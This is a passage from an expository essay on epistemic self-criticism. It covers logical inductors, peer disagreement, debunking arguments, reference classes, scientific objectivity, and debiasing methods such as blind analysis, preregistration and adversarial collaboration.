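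Christiano and his colleagues proved that consistent credences of this kind exist, but didn't provide a way to compute them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can, in principle, run on a computer. The paper starts from a different problem, which is that the laws of probability require a reasoner to be as sure of every logical truth as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, she has to be certain of it, even if she has had no time to work it out.

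Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this requirement with one about a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and the program's credence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A separate theorem prover slowly works out which sentences follow from some chosen theory. The program is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. They proved that computable logical inductors exist. If no fast method can predict the digits of π, for instance, a logical inductor will learn to give a credence of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular remote digit is 7.

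A logical inductor also comes to trust its later credences. Let *p* be some level of confidence, such as 0.8. In simplified notation, the self-trust theorem is

*E*(*T* × *H*) ≳ *p* × *E*(*H*).

*E* is the expected value, an average weighted by the program's credences today. *T* is 1 if a certain sentence is true and 0 if it is false. *H* is 1 if the program's credence in that sentence on some later day will be clearly above *p*, and 0 if it will be *p* or lower. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from a shortfall that shrinks towards 0 as the program runs longer".

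Suppose that today it has a credence of 0.5 that its later credence in the sentence will be clearly above 0.8. By the theorem, its credence that this will happen and the sentence will be true is at least about 0.4. So it expects to be right at least about 80 per cent of the time if it becomes more than 80 per cent confident.

The word "clearly" is needed because of sentences like the liar. One such sentence is true if and only if the program's later credence in it is below 0.8. If the program learned today that this credence would be above 0.8, it could deduce that the sentence was false, so a credence of 0.8 would be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let *H* rise gradually from 0 to 1 over a narrow range just above *p*, so that the program doesn't get exact information about its later credence.

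If a logical inductor's underlying theory is consistent, the inductor will learn to expect that the theorem prover won't reach a contradiction within any specified period, however long. It can't become certain that the prover will never reach one, because its credences approach certainty only in sentences that the theory proves.

This is closer to how sensible people trust their own thinking than a proof of consistency would be. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known construction is far too inefficient to use. The guarantees are also relative to the theory the program starts with. If someone gives it Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, it will grow certain of that axiom, and the self-trust theorem will still hold. Like Dawid's theorem about calibration, the result gives an outsider no reason to accept the reasoner's starting point.

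### What does not follow

Gödel's theorem implies that each system of the right kind leaves some sentence undecided. It is often taken to mean that some truths are beyond proof altogether, but another system can prove the undecided sentence, if only by adopting it as an axiom. The theorem also doesn't apply to every system. Tarski showed that a standard formal theory of Euclidean geometry proves or disproves every sentence in its language.

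Other writers have drawn the opposite conclusion, that the theorem reveals a special power of the human mind. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that people can't be machines, because for any consistent machine that does arithmetic, they can see the truth of a sentence that it can't prove. Putnam had already given what became the standard reply, that people can see only that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent, and they often can't tell whether a complicated machine is.

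Applying these theorems to a person's outlook requires a further leap, because they are about formal systems. No fixed list of axioms determines everything a person will come to believe, and she revises her beliefs when they lead to absurd conclusions. An inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, but she probably holds some inconsistent beliefs without believing everything. A critic could reply that her brain may be a kind of computer, so that some program would list everything she will ever assert. Even then, we could learn little about her from Gödel's theorem unless that list were consistent and included everything that follows logically from it, and few people's assertions meet those conditions.

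Mathematicians can have evidence that a system is consistent even without a proof. They have worked with arithmetic for centuries without deriving 0 = 1, which gives them some reason to think that nobody will. They have also found faults in systems from the inside. In 1932 the American logician Alonzo Church wrote to Gödel suggesting that the incompleteness theorems might not apply to a system Church had recently devised. Rosser and Stephen Kleene later proved that Church's system was inconsistent by showing that its own rules led to a contradiction.

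## How much of one's outlook should be set aside when checking it?

Unlike the rules of Church's system, most mistaken beliefs never lead to a contradiction, so a person who wants to test hers needs something to compare them with. She can get it by bracketing, which means temporarily setting some beliefs aside so that they cannot influence the test of their own reliability, though it is hard to decide how much to set aside. A teacher who suspects that she favours her nephew can ignore her impression of his essay and estimate what mark it deserves from the marks other teachers have given him. She still relies on her own outlook, because she trusts those teachers, but she no longer relies on the part of it that she doubts.

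### The restaurant bill

The philosopher David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, describes two friends who finish dinner and agree to add a 20 per cent tip, split the total and round each share up to a whole dollar. Each does the sum in her head. They have often done this before, and when their answers differed, a calculator showed that each was right about as often as the other. Neither is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. This time one gets $43 and the other $45.

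Suppose the bill was $71. With the tip it comes to $85.20, and half of that is $42.60, so $43 is right. The woman who got $43 might argue that since the share is $43, her friend must have made a mistake, so her friend's answer gives her no reason for doubt. But her friend could argue the same way from $45, so the argument can't show which of them made the mistake.

Under a principle Christensen calls Independence, a person deciding how far to trust someone else's opinion on a disputed question should not rely on the reasoning behind her own. If she and a friend disagree about a sum, for example, she has to set aside her steps as well as her answer. Otherwise she could start from "half of $85.20 is $42.60" and dismiss her friend just as easily. She may still use their track records and whatever else she knows about the two of them.

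Suppose each of them gets 95 per cent of such sums right, and that when both are wrong they give different answers. The chance that she is right and her friend wrong is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The chance of the reverse is the same, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.0025. Given that they disagree, her credence in $43 should be

0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.0475 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.49.

Adam Elga defends a more general rule, the equal weight view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022). Under this rule, someone who discovers a disagreement should be as confident that she is right as she would have been, before thinking the question through, that she would be right in a disagreement of that kind. The kind of disagreement depends on circumstances such as how much coffee each person has drunk and how absurd the other's answer seems. If the friend had announced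 $450, the woman could stick to her answer, because she would have expected to be right in most disagreements where the other person's figure was more than the whole bill.

So the view gives equal weight only to people she would have expected to be equally reliable, whom philosophers call epistemic peers. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, describe a stricter definition that requires peers to share all their evidence and be equally good at interpreting it. They admit that such pairs rarely, if ever, exist.

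Elga argues that anyone who favours herself over a peer will bootstrap, as Roxanne did with her petrol gauge. Suppose the two friends disagree about a hundred sums, and one of them gives herself a 70 per cent chance of being right each time. Without checking any answers, she will conclude that she got about 70 right and her friend at most about 30, and so that she is much better at arithmetic.

### Objections from Kelly and Lackey

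Thomas Kelly objects that this kind of bracketing throws away evidence. He imagines two peers, Right and Wrong, whose shared evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. Right arrives at 0.2 and Wrong at 0.8. If they average their credences, both end up at 0.5, and Kelly finds it implausible that Right has to move as far as Wrong when only Right judged the evidence well. He also imagines a case where the evidence again supports 0.2 but both people misread it, one reaching 0.7 and the other 0.9. The equal weight view seems to approve of their compromising on 0.8, even though the evidence doesn't support it.

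Christensen replies that the rule covers only one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion. Someone who misreads the original evidence and then responds properly to a friend's opinion still hasn't corrected her first mistake. So 0.5 can be rational for Right without being rational for Wrong. A third person who knew the evidence and both opinions should settle below 0.5, because for her the two opinions roughly cancel out. But Right can't count her own opinion as additional evidence for 0.2, since it is the opinion she is checking.

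This answers Kelly, but it also shows how little bracketing can promise. Wrong may follow the rule perfectly and still hold an unreasonable belief.

Christensen also denies that peers should always average their credences. Suppose a woman is 92 per cent confident of something, after allowing for the mistakes she usually makes, and learns that an equally good judge is 91 per cent confident. She should become more confident, because their close agreement is some evidence that she didn't make a mistake this time.

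Jennifer Lackey's objection concerns beliefs that a person has excellent reason to be sure of. Suppose both friends did the sum on paper and checked it repeatedly with a calculator. One got $43 every time, and the other says she got $45 every time. Many people think the first friend hardly needs to doubt her answer and that she may suspect something odd has happened to the other. But her only reason for suspicion seems to be that $45 is wrong, so Lackey concludes that Independence is false.

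Christensen defends the principle using Lackey's own notion of personal information. The woman knows that she isn't joking and that she was paying attention while she pressed the buttons, but she can't be as sure of either about her friend. A calculation shows why this matters so much more after careful checking. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the friend is giving a wrong answer as a joke.

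- If each of them slips in 5 per cent of sums, jokes explain very few disagreements. The woman's credence should be about 0.49 in her own answer and 0.48 in her friend's.
- If checking has reduced slips to one in 100,000, a joke is a hundred times more likely than a slip by either of them. Her credence in her own answer should be about 0.99.

She could have worked this out before she saw the bill, so she hasn't relied on the disputed sum.

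### Setting aside too little or too much

Bracketing can also handle disagreement about many things. Kelly describes a student of meteorology who finds that a classmate rejects a long list of her opinions, one after another. It would be strange if she had to lose confidence in all of them.

Christensen uses almanacs to explain why she need not. Suppose 99 per cent of almanacs are 98 per cent accurate, while the other 1 per cent, from a careless publisher, are only 1 per cent accurate. A woman has good reason to believe that hers is one of the accurate ones. She looks up a yes-or-no question and finds that a stranger's almanac gives the opposite answer. If the books' errors are independent, her credence in her own almanac's answer should fall from 0.98 to 0.60. If the books also disagree about a second question, her credence in the first answer should rise to about 0.93, and a third disagreement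 should take it above 0.99. Two accurate almanacs would rarely disagree so often, so the stranger's is probably one of the inaccurate ones.

She can reach this conclusion because she never set aside her belief that her own almanac is accurate. But Christensen then imagines a man in a foil hat, who tells her that most people are deluded and only those who wear foil hats can think clearly. The man disputes the beliefs she would use to dismiss him. If she sets aside everything he disputes, she has almost nothing left to judge him with. Keeping whatever she needs to dismiss him would guarantee the result of the check, and she could dismiss anybody the same way.

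Independence covers only how she assesses the man, not how she should respond to the result. *From Independence to Conciliationism* argues that the principle doesn't by itself lead to the view that people should revise their beliefs when others disagree. Christensen considers two rules for how to respond.

- She should revise her belief unless she has good independent reason to think that she is more likely to be right.
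- She should revise her belief only as far as she has good independent reason to think that the other person is as likely to be right as she is.

The first rule requires her to become less confident when she disagrees with the man in the foil hat, or with any sceptic who disputes everything. The second lets her largely ignore them, because the few beliefs she has left give her no strong reason to regard them as her equals. Christensen prefers the second rule.

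This rule avoids scepticism, but the man in the hat can use it too. Nearly everyone disputes nearly everything he says about the human mind, so he also has little left from which to conclude that they are his equals. By this rule, a man who rejected the whole of medicine would be under less pressure to reconsider than one who doubted a single vaccine. The problem is less severe in practice because, as Davidson argued, people who can understand each other already share a great many beliefs. The man presumably agrees, for example, that someone whose predictions keep failing is a poor guide.

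### Upbringing and evolution

People also begin to doubt a belief when they learn how they came to hold it. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences, while those from Harvard, where Quine taught, tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

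*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) asks when discovering that irrelevant factors influenced a belief should change a person's mind. The discovery can't always do so, because such factors influence every belief to some degree. Roger White argued in 2010 that the discovery matters only because it reveals that other intelligent people disagree. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed an entire population, people who found out would have reason to doubt their beliefs even though nobody disagreed with them.

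She describes an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients. Afterwards the experimenter reveals that hidden images in the video caused half of the participants to misread the data, but won't say which half. A participant who found the data convincing can't argue that since pets do help, she must have been in the unaffected half. The experimenter might have been tricked in a similar way, but she needn't worry because she has no evidence of it. The participant has learned that her error is probable enough to take seriously, not merely possible.

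Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, not merely because they lack independent reason to think they are right. If lacking such a reason were enough, they would have to stop trusting their senses, since Alston found no independent argument for the reliability of perception as a whole.

Her principle does count against Cohen. He thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers. If he set aside the arguments about the distinction, he had reason to think that one of them was leading its students astray, but no reason to think it was Harvard.

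Sharon Street raised a much broader worry in 2006. Natural selection favoured people who believed they ought to care for their children, because they left more descendants whether or not the belief was true. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone values, Street argued, it would be a remarkable coincidence if natural selection had led people to believe them. She compared expecting this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. She concluded that what is valuable depends on what people value, not that all moral beliefs are false.

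A sailor expects to miss Bermuda because she knows that it is a small island in a large ocean. To have a similar reason for doubting her moral beliefs, a person would need some idea of what is right to compare with what natural selection favoured. If she has set aside every moral belief, she has no such idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Elga makes much the same point about disagreement, arguing that someone who sets aside all her moral beliefs has too little left to judge whether they are reliable. Street could answer that the coincidence still needs explaining. That seems fair, but an unexplained coincidence is weaker evidence of error than the evidence available to the participant in the experiment.

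The argument from evolution works better against particular moral beliefs than against all of them at once. If someone learns that natural selection favoured people who cared more about their own group than about outsiders, she can set that preference aside and judge it by her other moral beliefs, such as the belief that pain is just as bad when the person feeling it was born abroad.

### When people disagree about the standards

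The friends at dinner both accepted that a calculator could settle their dispute. In 1985 Robert Fogelin described what he called deep disagreements, in which people lack this kind of common ground. He held that argument works only against a background of shared beliefs and procedures, and that disputes about abortion, for example, can come from a clash between underlying principles. Influenced by Wittgenstein's idea of hinges, he concluded that people cannot resolve such disputes by argument, though they may persuade each other in other ways.

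In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about many related moral, religious and factual questions. Elga thinks that once Ann has set all of these aside, there is no fact about how reliable she considers Beth. Christensen doubts this, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He is probably right that something remains, but Ann and Beth may also disagree about whether intelligent people are better judges of right and wrong.

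Michael Lynch focuses on disputes about principles of evidence. In one of his examples, one person thinks the fossil record is the best guide to the distant past, and the other trusts a sacred text. Neither can defend their own principle without relying on it. Lynch suggests they look for practical reasons instead. He asks people to imagine choosing methods of inquiry for a society they are about to join, without knowing which methods they will favour there. He thinks self-interest would lead them to choose methods that anyone can use and whose results others can repeat.

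This is a form of bracketing, since people make the choice without relying on the methods they trust now. It may give opponents a reason to adopt common standards for public purposes. But as Pritchard said about Wright's entitlement, a practical reason to use a method is not a reason to think its results are true. The believer may also refuse to play, because Lynch asks her to set aside what she is most certain of.

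### The outside view

Someone can also set aside nearly everything she knows about a particular case and ask only how similar cases turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of this in the 1970s, while leading a team in Israel that was writing a textbook on judgement and decision making. He asked everyone to estimate how long the rest of the work would take, and the answers ranged from eighteen months to two and a half years. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, and he rated the present team slightly below average. Yet his own estimate a few minutes earlier had been much like everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

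Kahneman called the first way of predicting the inside view and the second the outside view. The outside view protects a forecast from the forecaster's enthusiasm for her plan, because she leaves the plan out. She still has to decide which cases count as similar, and any case belongs to many classes. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. These figures are consistent, but an Englishman with tuberculosis would expect to suffer in Madeira based on the first and to benefit based on the second.

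Philosophers call this the reference class problem and used to treat it mainly as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that some version of it affects all the leading interpretations of probability. If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid choosing a reference class by adopting a different theory of probability.

A narrower reference class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer examples. Kahneman's team could have compared itself only with textbook teams led by well-known psychologists, and would probably have found none. The choice of class matters less if all the reasonable classes give similar answers, but they often don't when the question is about a whole outlook. Someone who wonders whether a well-tested theory in physics is true will be pessimistic if she counts every theory that experts once accepted, and more hopeful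 if she counts only theories that passed equally precise tests. She needs her opinions about physics to decide which comparison is fair, but she was trying to set those opinions aside.

### Applying the rule to itself

Conciliatory views of disagreement require people to move towards the opinion of anyone whose judgement they respect. Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, points out that someone who holds such a view won't eventually give in completely to a stubborn friend who keeps repeating himself. She expected him to repeat himself, so she learns nothing new after the first disagreement.

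A harder problem arises because philosophers disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Suppose a woman holds a conciliatory view and respects Kelly's judgement as much as her own. Kelly rejects her view, so by that view she should become less confident in it.

Elga had defended the equal weight view, but he concludes that a conciliatory view without exceptions is incoherent. He explains why with an example about consumer magazines.

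1. The editors of one magazine advise readers to buy only toaster X.
2. The editors of a rival magazine advise readers to buy only toaster Y.
3. The editors of the first magazine also advise readers to follow the rival's advice instead of theirs.

Readers of the first magazine can't follow all of its advice. Similarly, a person can't follow all the advice of their basic method for responding to evidence if it recommends a competing method, since the two will sometimes require different beliefs from the same evidence.

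Elga therefore recommends yielding to disagreement on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement itself. This looks like special pleading, because disagreement is a hard subject too. He answers that every basic method, meaning one that no further method governs, needs the same exemption. Editors who rank their own consumer magazine first every year aren't relaxing their standards, because they can't consistently recommend one toaster while telling readers that a magazine recommending a different one gives better advice.

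Other philosophers have tried to keep the rule without exempting it from doubt. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, argues that disagreement can require people to revise even beliefs they formed well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denies that someone who doubts the rule must stop following it. If she keeps following it, she is acting on a rule she thinks may be wrong, which is another case of epistemic akrasia. Littlejohn (2020) suggests that if the conciliatory view is right, it may be right to remain conciliatory however objectionable this seems.

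A person who accepts Elga's argument can still change her basic method in response to evidence, though the word "exempt" might suggest otherwise. The method can include instructions for replacing it, as long as it doesn't also give conflicting advice about what to believe afterwards. Similarly, the editors could consistently withdraw all their own recommendations and refer subscribers to the rival magazine.

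But his argument doesn't help anyone choose a method in the first place. The rival's editors also have to rank their own magazine first, and a person who never yields to anyone who disagrees is consistent. A reader who subscribes to both magazines will learn more by trying the two toasters than by comparing the editors' opinions of each other.

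## Which procedures make inquiry more impartial?

A reader who tries both toasters can still favour the one she already likes, perhaps by giving it the fresher bread. She can make the test fairer by cutting every slice from the same loaf and asking a friend to cover the brand names. She still has a standpoint, since she cares about crispness and thinks she can judge it by taste, but her preference for a brand can no longer affect the result.

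People want different things when they ask someone to be impartial. In *Objectivity's politics*, Crary reports competing ideas of what makes a person objective, including lack of prejudice, correct procedure and a completely abstract view. Nobody could be impartial if that meant having no standpoint, because a person without standards couldn't judge anything. Giving every standpoint equal weight would give a conspiracy theorist as much say about the brain as a neurologist. It would also require deciding how to count standpoints, since Christianity might count as one or as several hundred.

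A more modest demand is that people use procedures that don't favour their own conclusions. Procedures can meet this demand to different degrees, and covering the toasters meets it fairly well.

### The ideal of a view without a perspective

Scientists have not always wanted observations that could have come from anyone. Daston's *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* (1992) traces this ideal, called aperspectival objectivity, to eighteenth-century writing about morals and art. Hume told critics to forget their friendships and enmities when they judged a book, though he wanted them to be able to take up other people's points of view, not to have none. Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that to compare our own interests with a stranger's, we must view both as a third person with no connection to either of us would.

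Scientists of that period judged a report largely by who had made it. The Paris Academy of Sciences could not reproduce Johann Bernoulli's glowing barometers, even when it followed his instructions exactly. Its secretary blamed the failure on the oddness of nature because he didn't want to doubt such an eminent witness. Yet the Academy dismissed many reports of falling meteorites because the witnesses were illiterate peasants.

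By the mid-nineteenth century, scientists were exchanging measurements with many people they would never meet, so they needed results that didn't depend on knowing the observer. Daston argues that they adopted the ideal of an interchangeable observer, and that the main loss was skill. The French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey wanted a recording instrument to replace the doctor's finger on the pulse, because even an expert could not tell other people exactly what he felt. Astronomers stopped reporting useful details, such as whether the observer had a cold or the telescope wobbled.

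Daston does not explain why the observations that are easiest to share should be closest to reality. Galison (2015) similarly treats objectivity as one virtue among several, which can conflict with accuracy and even with truth. But the peasants were right about the meteorites, and the Academy might have learned this sooner if it had cared less about who they were.

### Criticism from other standpoints

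Interchangeable observers can all make the same mistake. Engineers who test seat belts only on dummies built like an average man won't learn how the belt fits a pregnant woman, however often they repeat the test. The American philosopher Helen Longino therefore looks for objectivity in communities whose members notice one another's assumptions. She asks what a community needs for criticism to change anyone's mind, whereas Popper asked people to be open to criticism. Rolin (2021) lists Longino's four conditions.

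- The community has publicly recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Its members take up criticism, so that their beliefs change over time in response to it. Merely tolerating critics is not enough.
- It has publicly recognised standards to which critics can appeal.
- Intellectual authority is equal, but in a "tempered" way, so that power doesn't decide arguments although expertise still counts.

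As Lee and Schunn explain, on this approach objectivity comes in degrees and belongs to communities and their procedures, not to individuals.

Longino also thinks that vigorous criticism requires a diversity of perspectives. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, objects that this would apparently require a community to cultivate racist and sexist scientists, even Nazi ones. Longino's defenders usually answer that such people don't respond to criticism and so fail her second condition. Hicks thinks this answer misses what is wrong with Nazis. Their moral views are odious, and Hicks considers that reason enough to marginalise them. If Hicks is right, a community needs moral judgement as well as good procedures to decide whom to include.

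They also need judgement to apply the second condition. A community that changed its theories whenever anyone objected would be easy to manipulate, and tobacco companies spent decades paying people to cast doubt on whether smoking causes cancer. But if its members are allowed to dismiss objections they consider worthless, they might dismiss good ones too.

The American philosopher Sandra Harding favours what she calls strong objectivity, which she discusses in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding 1993). *Objectivity for Sciences from Below* describes it as starting inquiry from the experiences of people who have traditionally had no part in producing knowledge, such as women and minorities. Their distance from a discipline can help them see assumptions that everyone inside it shares. *Why Standpoint Matters* calls the central idea an inversion thesis, that people whom society marginalises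 may know some things better than those with more power. For example, a hospital cleaner may know better than the managers who wrote the safety rules which ones the staff ignore.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* names three controversies about standpoint theory. One is false universalism, since women, for instance, don't all have the same experiences. Another is relativism. The third is the bias paradox, which arises because standpoint theorists criticise mainstream science for being partial and then recommend starting from another partial view.

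Sandra Harding's claim that research should start from the lives of marginalized people is easier to defend as advice about where to look for hidden assumptions than as a rule about whose conclusions to accept. Hospital managers, for example, can check what a cleaner tells them by watching the wards. But they still have to decide which outsiders to ask, because being an outsider doesn't by itself make someone worth consulting.

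### Why trying to be fair is not enough

Examining one's own biases may not replace outside criticism, because people can learn about a bias without concluding that it affected them. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as objectivity and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. These 79 then read that most people do this, and predicted how the most accurate measures available would rate them. Only 19 expected a less flattering result. Most of the others thought their self-ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

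Some of the students may well have been better than average, so the experiment can't show which of them were wrong. A further experiment avoided this problem by assigning the bias at random. Pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one student in each pair that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test was more valid than her partner did. Students in these pairs thought the scores had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own.

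Intelligence doesn't seem to make people more impartial. People tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, and in 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that this blind spot tended to be larger in people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, although they were generally no less prone to the biases.

Specific instructions may reduce bias more than good intentions do. In *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston 1984), people weighed new evidence on a social issue or tested an impression of someone's personality. Getting them to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. For instance, someone reading a study that supports her view could ask whether she would find its methods equally convincing if the results had gone the other way.

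The benefit may be hard to reproduce. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) compared this technique with teaching people about bias and with telling them about social norms. Only telling them about norms reduced their tendency to choose reading that agreed with their views, and none of the three significantly reduced their tendency to judge evidence in favour of those views.

Longer training has had mixed results. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, reviewed 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. On average, training improved performance by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect, and every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias. It was also uncertain whether participants applied the lessons outside the classroom.

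*Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports much larger effects, lasting at least 16 months, from a university course in critical thinking. The students became less likely to make four mistakes, including continuing with a bad project because of what they had already spent on it and inferring a cause from a correlation. These results are encouraging, but students can learn a rule against each of those mistakes, and it is harder to write a rule for recognizing when they are judging their own side too leniently.

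### One data set, many answers

Researchers might still hope that data will correct their biases. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues 2018), 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to send off dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Each team chose its own statistical method and which other factors, such as a player's position, to account for.

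The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for players with very dark skin than for those with very light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant effect. No team found a significant effect the other way, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. Neither the analysts' expertise, their earlier opinions, nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work explained much of the variation.

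Much of the disagreement probably arose because the question was ambiguous. Someone could take it to mean whether dark-skinned players get more red cards for any reason, or whether referees treat two players differently when they differ only in skin colour. Under the second reading, the analyst has to allow for factors such as the positions they play in. When the question is limited to discrimination, hundreds of different statistical models give results within a much narrower range. A more precise question can therefore remove some of the disagreement, but someone still has to choose which one to ask.

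In 2022 the sociologist Nate Breznau and his colleagues published a larger study, in which 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare policies. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, about a sixth were significantly positive, and the rest were not clearly different from zero. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, but these decisions explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the estimates.

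The economist George Borjas and Breznau later found that teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams that opposed it. This result differs from the football study's, perhaps because people have stronger views about immigration than about referees.

The problem extends beyond social science. In 2025 the ecologist Elliot Gould and colleagues reported on 174 teams that analysed data about birds or trees. Most teams studying blue tits found that chicks with more siblings grow less, but estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none, and a few teams found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

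Seeing the whole range of answers protects a reader from trusting one team too much. But the average answer isn't neutral, because the teams volunteered and the organisers chose the data and the question for all of them.

### Hiding the answer

In a blind analysis, the people making decisions don't know how those decisions will affect the result. For instance, Silberzahn and colleagues had two people rate the footballers' skin tone from photographs without telling them what the study was about. The two sets of ratings agreed closely. Blinding kept the raters from shading their judgements to suit a theory, but misleading lighting in some photographs could still have led them both to the same wrong ratings.

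Physicists sometimes hide a result from themselves until they have finished checking their work. Otherwise, they may look hard for errors while the result seems wrong and stop looking once it seems right. At Fermilab, near Chicago, a team measured how fast particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field. To hide the result, two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a slightly wrong rate and kept the rate secret until the team finished its checks in 2021.

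The measurement appeared to conflict with the standard theory of particles. But on the day the team published it, another group published a new calculation of the theory's prediction that was closer to the measured value. By 2025 theorists had adopted predictions based on calculations of that kind, and the conflict had largely disappeared. The secret clock had protected the measurement from wishful thinking, but physicists still needed other ways to decide which prediction to compare it with.

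### Registering a plan in advance

A researcher who sees her results before choosing an analysis can try many and report the one that worked. Suppose she makes 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by accident. The chance that at least one will is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

She can rule this out by first publishing a plan that says which test she will run. Some journals go further and agree to publish a study on the strength of its plan, whatever the results. PCI RR's *Does familiarity really breed contempt?* records that Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews such plans, accepted one. Nobody had collected any of the data at that point.

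In 2021 the psychologist Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared ordinary psychology articles with articles that journals had accepted before the results were known. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles but only 44 per cent of the others. Some of the difference may arise because researchers register riskier hypotheses, but psychologists are unlikely to be right 96 per cent of the time.

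Repeating old studies supports the same conclusion. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, examines a theory about how people think about distant things. The auditors repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with two and a half times as many participants, and 19 failed to replicate.

A plan can be bad, and people disagree about which plans are bad. When dozens of laboratories repeated a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance and didn't find the expected effect, critics questioned whether the design had given participants a real sense of choice. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses what people may conclude from such a failure.

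A plan can also be too narrow. If the woman with the trick coin had registered a plan only to count heads, she would have found nothing odd about 50 heads followed by 50 tails. She could still report the pattern, as long as she said she hadn't planned to look for it.

Registration also does not determine which questions are worth funding. Davis-Stober, Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) point out in *How can we make sound replication decisions* that resources for replication are limited, and they examine the different values scientists can use to decide which findings to repeat.

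### Designing a test with an opponent

Researchers who register a plan may still choose a test that their own theory is likely to pass. Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral party to run it.

A large example, published in *Nature* in April 2025, tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and it arises mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and researchers who were committed to neither theory collected the data.

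The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

| What the test examined | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity while a picture stays visible | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back that lasts as long as the picture | Lasting activity at the back, but generally no second burst at the front |
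| Areas that work in step | Brief links between the front and visual areas | Lasting links within the back | Some links between the front and visual areas, but no lasting links within the back |

The researchers also found that the front of the brain carried information about what people were seeing, as the workspace theory requires, but not about everything they saw. So some of each theory's predictions succeeded, while others that its supporters had considered important failed.

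Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory suggested that the electrodes had covered too little of the back of the brain to detect the lasting links. Supporters of the workspace theory suggested that participants might not have been consciously attending when a picture disappeared. Both explanations are possible, and further experiments can test them. But as Quine would have expected, the camps' agreement on what counts against a theory didn't settle which part of the theory, or of the experiment, was wrong.

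An adversarial collaboration prevents either side from setting its rival an unfair test, but it doesn't help theories whose supporters aren't taking part. After one such collaboration released its first results in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory, one of the theories it tested, pseudoscience. They objected partly because the theory had been presented as a leading one, a judgement the organisers had made before any test began.

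### Scoring dated forecasts

People can also state their forecasts as probabilities and check them against what happens. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score for such forecasts in 1950. Forecasters usually report the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, without subtracting it from 1, so lower scores are better.

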